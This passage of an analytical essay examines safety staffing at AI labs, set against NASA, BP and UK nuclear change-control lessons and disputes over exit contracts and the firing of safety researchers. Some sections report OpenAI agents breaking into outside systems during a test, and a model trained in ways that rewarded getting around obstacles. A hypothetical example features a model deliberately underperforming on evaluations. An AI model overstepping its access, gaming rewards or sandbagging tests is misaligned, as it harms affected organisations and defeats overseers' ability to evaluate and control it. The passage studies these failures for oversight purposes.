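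This fits the argument about bargaining power, that safety staff can see a problem but can't get the company to accept a delay, better than the idea that OpenAI had lost everyone who understood the danger. Sutskever might have persuaded the company to delay in 2023, but two employees writing emails in 2026 did not.

The decision of June 27 is harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to the agents before they decided not to stop the test. A different team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. If the on-call staff didn't know about that, OpenAI had the communication problem that critics expect when a lab divides safety work by subject, although it had not yet done so. More experienced staff might have stopped the test, or they might have made the same mistake, because no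 lab had dealt with anything on this scale before.

#### What the outside review covered

OpenAI asked METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to examine the incident. Their review can't settle the question about staffing. According to METR's statement of its scope, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the reviewers wanted to understand how the models behaved. The review excluded OpenAI's own investigation, OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, and earlier incidents during training. The reviewers concentrated on July 7 to 13, weeks after the most important staff decisions.

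The reviewers also had little time. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 working days between them. To read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, each would have had to finish about 72 a day. Instead they relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Jackson and Ford add that the reviewers got a much more complete set of data only near the end, and that it greatly changed their understanding of the incident.

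### The "Critical" finding and the training pause

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's safety work held up after the changes of July 2026. On August 7, about a week after the reported end of the Preparedness team, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra. It was still testing the model and had not concluded that Astra met the definition, though news reports sometimes describe the announcement as a rating. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had placed all its earlier models at "High" or below.

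OpenAI then acted as if the higher level applied. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that on August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning* on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI said the new security work had caused costly delays to its research. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work when it moved paused projects to safer systems.

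These decisions were expensive, and a lab that had stopped caring about safety would probably not have made them. But OpenAI did not say which staff judged Astra or who proposed the pause, and the Hugging Face incident had given its executives strong reasons to be cautious, however its staff were organised.

August was too early to learn much about the reorganisation's effects. Most of the people who tested Astra had probably done the same job with the same tests in June. If the new structure weakens OpenAI's testing, the effect is more likely to appear in 2027, when staff have to design tests for risks that nobody at the company has assessed before.

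### Why it is hard to blame departures

#### The models changed too

Labs lost safety staff in the same years that their models became far more capable. In the Hugging Face incident, 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that was unusually persistent. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. A fully staffed lab might have trained the same model and been equally surprised by it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the incident expect that better security alone will not prevent more incidents as agents improve.

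Anthropic retains staff much better than OpenAI does, but Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Decoder reported that METR has recorded dozens of less serious cases of misbehaviour across all the major companies. So this kind of incident can happen at a lab that hasn't lost its safety team. Losing safety staff could still make incidents more frequent or harder to stop, but a handful of cases at three companies are too few to show whether it does.

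#### Troubled labs have both problems

Bad management can drive safety staff away and lead to accidents. In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, half are badly run. Each badly run lab has an 80% chance of losing its safety team in a given year and, separately, an 80% chance of a serious incident. For each well-run lab, both chances are 20%. On average, 34 of the 50 labs that lost their teams would also have an incident, compared with 16 of the 50 that kept them. Losing a team would appear to more than double the risk, even though it has no effect in this example.

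Departures of safety staff are probably both a result of problems at a lab and a cause of more, because once the people who asked for better monitoring have left, perhaps nobody will ask for it again.

#### Labs choose what to disclose

Good safety staff find problems that would otherwise stay hidden, so a lab can look worse because its safety work is better. For example, a lab might have 20 serious incidents each year. A strong team finds 15 of them, and after half the team leaves, the remaining staff find five. If the lab reports everything it finds, its reported incidents will fall by two thirds and its record will seem to improve.

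Outsiders can correct for this only if they have enough access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

Reviewers also depend on staff who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outside reviewers, including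 about staff shortages.

METR wants labs to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The researchers would mainly try to find out what motives drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. They could do that without asking whether the people on call on June 27 had heard about the May warning, or who at OpenAI had the authority to stop the test.

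## What accident inquiries and safety regulators say about cutting safety staff

METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents behaved, not whether the company had enough safety staff. Inquiries into accidents in other industries have often examined both the technical failure and the organisation behind it. Their findings show how cuts and reorganisations weakened safety work elsewhere, though they can't show how dangerous an AI lab is. British nuclear sites must check the effects of such changes before making them, a precaution that fits David Robinson's call for labs to learn from nuclear plants.

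### Challenger and the "silent safety program"

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced the failure to a faulty joint design that NASA and its contractor, Thiokol, had come to treat as an acceptable risk. It described the flawed decision to launch as a contributing cause.

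The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony, and it called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch, when Thiokol and NASA's Marshall centre discussed whether to go ahead.

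NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had a staff of only 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. At Marshall, which managed the boosters, the safety workforce shrank while flights increased. Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware.

These staff missed a clear pattern. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had a problem with the O-rings in these joints, but more than half of the next 16 did. Marshall's head of quality later admitted that the data "just jumps off the page at you", but nobody had assembled it. NASA had also "streamlined" its reporting rules in 1983, and senior shuttle managers then stopped receiving the centres' reports on flight safety problems.

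A panel on crew safety might have noticed the pattern, but when its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another group that did not take over its work. The Commission concluded that the shuttle programme then had "no focal point for flight safety". Critics of OpenAI's decision to divide its preparedness work by subject fear a similar result.

NASA had apparently cut its safety staff because managers thought "routine" flights needed less checking. The Commission rejected this reasoning because the shuttle was still a new system with little history, and more flights meant more problems to track. AI labs that release models more often are in much the same position.

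The Commission said that a properly working safety organisation might have prevented the accident, but it did not claim that the cuts caused it. Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. A safety officer on the call might have changed the decision but could easily have lost the same argument. The O-ring pattern is a stronger argument for more staff, because someone with enough time could have found it at any point in the previous two years.

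### Columbia and the safety staff who said little

In January 2003 a piece of foam from the fuel tank hit Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam".

NASA and its contractors cut the shuttle workforce by 42%, from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. They did so because the shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and because some people believed that NASA had overreacted to Challenger by adding too many layers of inspection. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency for most of this period, followed a management theory in which the people who do the work are mainly responsible for its quality and separate checks can be counterproductive.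 Elon Musk has defended xAI's lack of a separate safety department in similar terms.

José Garcia, a senior engineer, warned President Clinton in a 1995 letter that NASA was about to remove one of the two teams that checked each other's work before a launch. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle programme at NASA headquarters, resigned over a plan to restore the management structure it had before the Challenger accident. Like Paul Christiano at OpenAI, he later came back to a more senior safety role.

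Some of NASA's cuts probably did little harm. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged that a 1994 review had found that the agency made the first cuts mainly through greater efficiency. In 1996 NASA's outside safety panel also found no unacceptable risks in the agency's plan to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor. In 1999, after several close calls, another team warned that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's ability to manage risk. A reorganisation can therefore pass an early review and still do damage that takes years to appear.

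A good safety record is not much reassurance. NASA flew 87 missions in a row without losing a shuttle between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. If each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, in line with a 1989 estimate by Congress's technology advisers, a run that long would happen about one time in six (0.98⁸⁷ ≈ 17%). Two accidents are also too few to prove that the cuts to safety staff made flights more dangerous.

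The best evidence that NASA lost important know-how is the way engineers used a computer model called Crater during Columbia's flight. They used it to estimate how badly the foam had damaged the shuttle, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model. Responsibility for this work had recently moved away from a more experienced team in Huntington Beach, California, who might have warned against using Crater in this way. Nobody asked them, and safety staff did not check the analysis. Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, avoided the same kind of mistake when she doubted a surprisingly low score. A better estimate might not have saved the crew, but it would have given managers a reason to inspect the wing.

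#### Who paid the safety staff

Safety staff attended the main meetings during Columbia's final flight but were largely silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this partly on funding, because NASA's centres sold safety services to the programmes they checked. The shuttle programme could therefore decide how much safety work to buy. One manager held four overlapping posts and had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

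After the Challenger disaster, the Rogers Commission asked for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but most safety staff still depended on the programmes for funding. A lab could make the same mistake by appointing a head of safety who reports to the chief executive while research managers still control the evaluators' pay and computing power.

The Board's findings also give some support to people who want safety staff to work alongside model builders. It complained that NASA's system safety engineers were separated from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the shuttle's design. It recommended creating a group of engineers, funded directly by headquarters, who would set the technical requirements and have sole authority to waive them. This would combine engineering knowledge with independence from the managers responsible for the schedule.

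The Board used the Aerospace Corporation as one of its models. The corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks may explain part of the difference, but the rockets and budgets probably differed too.

### Texas City and the missing second operator

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of an open stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Shortly before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid instead of the usual six and a half or so, but a badly calibrated instrument showed a level below nine feet and falling.

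In 1999, BP ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25%. Its Texas City refinery then cut the number of control board operators in one area from two to one, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007). In 2003, it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A BP review that year recommended a second operator during startups, but the refinery never provided one. The refinery also cut its central training staff from 30 people in 1997 to 8 in 2004, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

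The refinery also had no rules for handing over work between shifts. The operator kept a drain valve closed partly because he believed he had been told not to send liquid to the storage tanks. That instruction had come by phone and was in neither the logbook nor the startup procedure. If an unwritten instruction can cause confusion within hours, a lab should expect more confusion when it loses an evaluator who has worked there for three years.

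The explosion had causes beyond one operator's overwork. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists root causes and contributing causes separately. It rules out distraction as a contributing factor, but the investigators thought the operators were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. A flare system, which burns off escaping gas safely, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, but BP had decided against installing one, partly because of the cost.

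These were mostly operators and trainers, not specialist safety staff, but the CSB's main conclusion applies to both. BP had not reviewed the safety effects of its budget cuts, staff reductions or reorganisations, and the CSB concluded that the disaster would have been "less likely" if BP had done so. It asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, to make such reviews compulsory. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* records that, in March 2025, this was the only one of its 26 Texas City recommendations still open.

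### How British nuclear sites handle a change in staff

Britain already requires these reviews at nuclear sites. Licence condition 36, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces in full in *LC 36*, requires a site's operator to keep enough money and people to run the site safely. The operator must also control any change to its structure or resources that could affect safety, and ONR can order the operator to halt a change.

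The operator starts by recording a *nuclear baseline*, a list of every post that could affect nuclear safety and the skills each one needs. The list can include posts in finance or human resources. ONR expects the operator to show that the baseline is large enough rather than just copy the existing organisation chart. Filling a post does little for safety if the person in it lacks the time or skill to do the job.

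Before changing anything, the operator grades the proposal by how much harm it could do if managers planned it badly or carried it out badly. Under ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), this grade must ignore any planned precautions, because those might fail. There are usually four categories:

- Category 1 changes need ONR's formal agreement.
- Category 2 changes go to ONR at least 20 working days in advance, and ONR can ask to review them before they proceed.
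- Category 3 and 4 changes go into a register that inspectors can sample.

Inspectors also look for "salami slicing", in which managers divide a major change into small ones that each seem harmless.

A qualified person who did not write the proposal then challenges the grade. For a major change, the operator may also need advice from its nuclear safety committee. ONR encourages operators to consult the staff affected, since they often know things about their jobs that nobody else does.

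The operator must finish any necessary preparation, such as training a successor, before a qualified person approves the start of the change. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates most other British workplaces, gave similar advice to oil, gas and chemical companies in 2003, recommending that they trace each existing task to someone in the new organisation. But this is guidance, and those companies have no equivalent of the nuclear licence condition.

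Afterwards the operator watches for early signs of trouble, such as more overtime or a growing maintenance backlog. If the possible harm is serious, it may need to remain able to reverse the change for a while. It also reviews the result once the change is complete.

The procedure works better for decisions by managers than for resignations. ONR doesn't normally expect a full review when one person replaces another in the same post. But several departures from one area, or a post that stays empty for a long time, should prompt one.

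### An example: splitting a 12-person risk team

Suppose an AI lab has a 12-person team that assesses catastrophic risks, and its head of research wants to divide the team by subject. Under the nuclear procedure, the lab would first write down who does what.

| Work | People | Who else can do it | After the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the team | 1 | The report writer | Post ends |
| Biology tests | 3 | Each other | Biology group |
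| Cyber tests | 3 | Each other | Security group |
| AI self-improvement tests | 2 | Each other | Research group |
| Maintaining the shared testing program | 1 | Nobody | Infrastructure group |
| Looking for new kinds of risk | 1 | Nobody | Policy group |
| Comparing results and writing the release report | 1 | The team's head | Security group |

Neither the engineer who maintains the testing program nor the researcher who looks for new risks has a deputy before the change. The report writer would lose her deputy when the head's post ends. A headcount would not show this problem, because 11 of the 12 people keep their jobs.

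After the split, nobody's main job would be to consider all the risks together. The head of research would be the lowest-level manager over all the groups, but would probably read only summaries. The report writer could still compare the results, though her new manager in the security group might prefer her to work on cyberattacks.

If the change went badly, the lab could release a model that had deliberately done poorly on several tests, because nobody had compared the transcripts. The change therefore belongs in one of the top two categories, however good the manager's plan is. If the lab assessed the seven moves separately, each might look minor, as moving one engineer to the infrastructure group sounds like a routine IT matter.

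Next, a reviewer from outside the research division would interview all 12 people. She might learn two things that aren't on the organisation chart: the engineer repairs the testing program twice a week, and the biology and cyber testers discover shared problems at the team's weekly meeting.

The lab would then make four arrangements before cutting the head's job. A second engineer would maintain the program alone for two weeks, and a colleague would start learning how to look for new risks. One of the biology testers would write a full release report while the head was still there to correct it. The report writer's new manager would agree in writing to keep half of the writer's time free for comparing results.

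The lab should choose its warning signs before the split, while it can still measure what is normal. Within three months, any of these would suggest that the change was failing:

- Repairs to the testing program take more than three days on average, compared with one day before.
- A release report arrives after the launch meeting or leaves out a subject.
- The groups go a whole month without telling each other about an odd result, when they used to share about four.
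- The lab gives two groups one half each of an invented warning sign, and nobody connects the halves within two weeks.

The groups could share no odd results in a month by chance, but that isn't very likely. If they shared four a month on average, at random times, they would share none in about 2% of months (e⁻⁴).

To keep the change reversible, the lab could leave the head's post and budget in place for those three months while the head works elsewhere in the company. If two of the warning signs appeared, it would reunite the team. It should also check again after a year or more, since the problems with NASA's reorganisation took about three years to become obvious.

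OpenAI may have done something like this before it divided its preparedness work, but in its public reply to the reports it did not explain how it had assessed the change.

### What AI rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the first part of the nuclear licence condition. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning clear responsibility for managing severe risks and to giving the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They must also give staff who assess risks sufficient independence. If OpenAI had made the commitment on resources in 2023, its Superalignment team would have had a stronger argument for its computing power.

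But the code has no procedure for checking a reorganisation in advance. A company that changes who is responsible for what may have to update the safety framework it gives the European AI Office, but it doesn't need the office's consent. The code is also voluntary, although companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, and the company must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. A lab that names its preparedness team in the framework might therefore have to explain why it closed the team. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a lab that mentions only "relevant experts" could close the team without changing its framework.

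New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. When a developer names a senior person, the regulator knows whom to contact but learns little about whether that person has enough evaluators. Both states' laws focus more on what a company publishes and reports than on how many people it employs.

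The labs' frameworks give formal authority to a few senior posts, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but a lab could not tell from this whether only one engineer can repair its tests.

### Whether nuclear rules suit AI

AI companies could reasonably object that nuclear engineers know what they are protecting against. Engineers can use decades of experience with reactors and detailed operating standards to work out which posts a site needs, while AI labs are still discovering the risks. A staffing baseline set in 2023 might have kept people on OpenAI's persuasion tests, which the company later dropped from its framework, but included no one to watch for agents that build their own message boards.

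The procedure could also slow a lab down. Twenty working days, or four weeks, may be as long as the gap between two model releases. Extra paperwork also doesn't always improve safety. The Columbia board complained that NASA's detailed processes had produced huge amounts of data and "unwarranted consensus", but little effective communication.

However, much of the procedure doesn't depend on knowing the hazards well. A lab can find out which tests only one person can run without knowing which test will matter most. Uncertainty also makes experienced staff more valuable, as the Rogers Commission argued when it rejected NASA's idea that shuttle flights had become routine. ONR already accepts that companies building new nuclear sites change quickly and may not be "right first time", and it wants their procedures to help them develop.

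AI labs would find the grading step the hardest to copy. Nuclear operators can judge a change against a safety case, a detailed argument for why a site is safe, but an AI lab would often have to guess how much harm a weaker team could cause. No outside regulator would have ONR's power to stop a reorganisation, so the lab's managers could grade their own plans as low-risk and carry on.

ONR's guides describe what inspectors expect and don't measure results, so they are not evidence that the procedure prevents accidents. A lab could still try the simpler parts with little effort. For a team of 12, listing the posts and deputies would take perhaps a day, and training one more person to maintain the testing program might take a few weeks.

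## What people who leave are allowed to say and do

When a safety researcher leaves a lab, what they know could still help their old colleagues, other labs, regulators and the public. Contracts and whistleblower laws affect who the researcher can tell. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, resigns because her lab released a model before she had finished testing it.

### What an exit contract can restrict

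A *confidentiality duty* forbids employees to reveal their employer's private information, and it usually continues after they leave. Ines could use her skill at designing tests in her next job, but she couldn't take the test questions with her. She could probably say in public that the release was rushed, but she couldn't publish the scores that would support her claim. Her old colleagues have the same duty, so her successor could ask her what an old note meant but couldn't show her the new result that prompted the question.

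There are exceptions. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. But releasing a model after a hurried test may be legal, in which case the Act wouldn't help Ines.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete clauses for some of its staff in Britain. The clauses lasted six months for some people and up to a year for others, and DeepMind paid the staff during that time. Google said it used the clauses selectively. California law makes almost all such clauses void, so Jan Leike could join Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. Under a one-year clause in London, he would have had to wait until May 2025.

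A lab could use the paid months for an unusually long handover. It could also let people join a government or a non-profit evaluator immediately, since neither competes with it to build models.

Severance pay can restrict speech too, because companies often pay it only to people who sign a release. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI's severance and other agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities, for instance by making them give up federal rewards for whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports.

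Senator Chuck Grassley soon joined the calls for OpenAI to show that it wasn't silencing staff (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). If the allegations were right, OpenAI's terms for staff were harder to justify than a ban on public criticism, because a regulator can investigate a secret without publishing it.

### OpenAI's threat to vested shares

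People who leave a lab early normally keep the shares they have already earned, called *vested* shares, and lose only the rest. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents put vested shares at risk too.

In the same week that Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested shares.

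Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April. The New York Times put the shares he stood to lose at about $1.7 million. Because he hadn't signed, he could say publicly that people leaving had to choose between signing and risking their shares, which those who had signed could not safely confirm.

OpenAI told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so if people refused to sign. That may well be true, but the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because an employee with a week to decide and millions of dollars at stake had no way to know that it wouldn't.

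Altman apologised on May 18, saying that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. A few days later Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back, and Altman had signed some of them. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so this doesn't prove that he lied. The documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from the share sales it organised. Because OpenAI was private, these sales were almost the only way to turn the shares into money, so excluding a critic could have hurt them badly even if OpenAI never took back their shares.

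On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the agreement, so Kokotajlo presumably kept the shares he had been ready to lose. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Their confidentiality duties stayed in force.

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's exit agreements, like OpenAI's, had contained non-disparagement terms. He said that Anthropic was removing them and that people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns. There is no public evidence that Anthropic threatened anyone's vested shares.

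In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked for stronger protection for staff who raise concerns inside a company or in public, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In the full text, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public if that failed.

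Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details of what had gone wrong. Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories' contracts prevented them from saying more or they had nothing specific to reveal.

A group of senators also questioned OpenAI that summer. In their *Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked whether the company itself followed the strict policies against retaliation that it required of its suppliers.

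### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to review it. Wang was a programme manager (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

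The Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to a September article in The Information about Astra. The article described a design that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see, and OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that the three had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, the other organisation that reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

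#### OpenAI's account

In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a pattern of misconduct with several violations and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

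#### The researchers' account

All three deny misconduct, and each gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

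On October 8 they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and wrote that their dismissals had left current employees "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end or limit METR's work. ABC News reported that, according to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

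#### What is not public

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers shared, whom they shared it with or which rules they broke. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and set a deadline of November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

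Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak could have had permission to discuss the Hugging Face attack with METR and still have told somebody something it didn't cover. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because a careful person keeping private conversations off a phone would use them, as would a person hiding a leak. The missing messages might equally have cleared the three.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, such as protecting the secret it believes the three revealed, but those reasons don't explain why it would refuse to give them a written explanation in private. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

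The warning about frightened colleagues comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. It is still plausible, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid it. The fear about METR has not come true so far, since OpenAI agreed in November to let METR and three other organisations send in assessors. But OpenAI kept control over which employees can speak freely to Apollo Research's assessors.

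### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time in safety. The Information reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, neither the company nor that report revealed what the two had allegedly leaked.

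Aschenbrenner gave his side that June, in an interview that Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with some board members. According to him, the company reprimanded him and later told him the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

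In both cases, the employees had criticised the company internally and talked to outside researchers, and OpenAI said that the criticism was not the reason. However, Aschenbrenner identified the document he had shared, so people could argue about whether sending it was reasonable. The 2026 case has no such document. It also involves people whose duties included contact with outsiders, so OpenAI's rules on that contact matter much more.

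His case also shows that not all safety researchers want labs to be more open. He lost his job over an alleged leak after complaining that OpenAI protected its secrets badly.

### The case for secrecy

A lab has strong reasons to control what its staff reveal. A spy who learned how Astra works could save a rival or a hostile government years of research. The danger from insiders is also real. Free Press Journal reported that shortly before the October dismissals, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

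Secrecy can also protect safety. If Astra's design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, revealing details that help other labs copy it would make their models harder to monitor too. Ines's biology test is another example, because a list of the questions that matter most could guide someone who wanted to build a weapon.

A lab cannot easily let each employee judge what is safe to share. Someone who knows only one part of a system may remove everything that looks sensitive and still reveal something important to a reader who knows the rest. It is therefore reasonable to require staff to use approved channels, and banning disappearing messages for work would help the lab find out what went wrong after a leak.

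These arguments justify keeping technical details confidential, but not a non-disparagement clause, because Ines could say that her managers ignored her without revealing anything about how the model works. They also don't justify hiding every embarrassing incident. According to Nolan's October article, OpenAI knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers did. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

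### Resigning in public

Some people use their departure to tell the public what worries them. In February 2026, two researchers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, did so within days of each other. Barrett (2026) described this as part of an *AI safety shake-up*.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his farewell letter on X. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen, including inside the company, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He wrote a good deal about how he felt but gave no example of a decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so readers could check almost none of it.

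Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising would eventually give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had revealed. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig thought the first advertisements would probably follow those rules but doubted that later ones would. She could make this argument without revealing confidential information, because the advertisements were public.

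Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 7, 2026 got much more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff did not fully understand the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

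*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two colleagues still at Anthropic then supported some of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies building.

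Their support is valuable because critics can't dismiss current employees as people who left with a grudge. But Hubinger and Marks mainly confirmed how dangerous Anthropic's staff think the technology is, which is different from agreeing that the company behaves irresponsibly. Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low. Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to slow releases together, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

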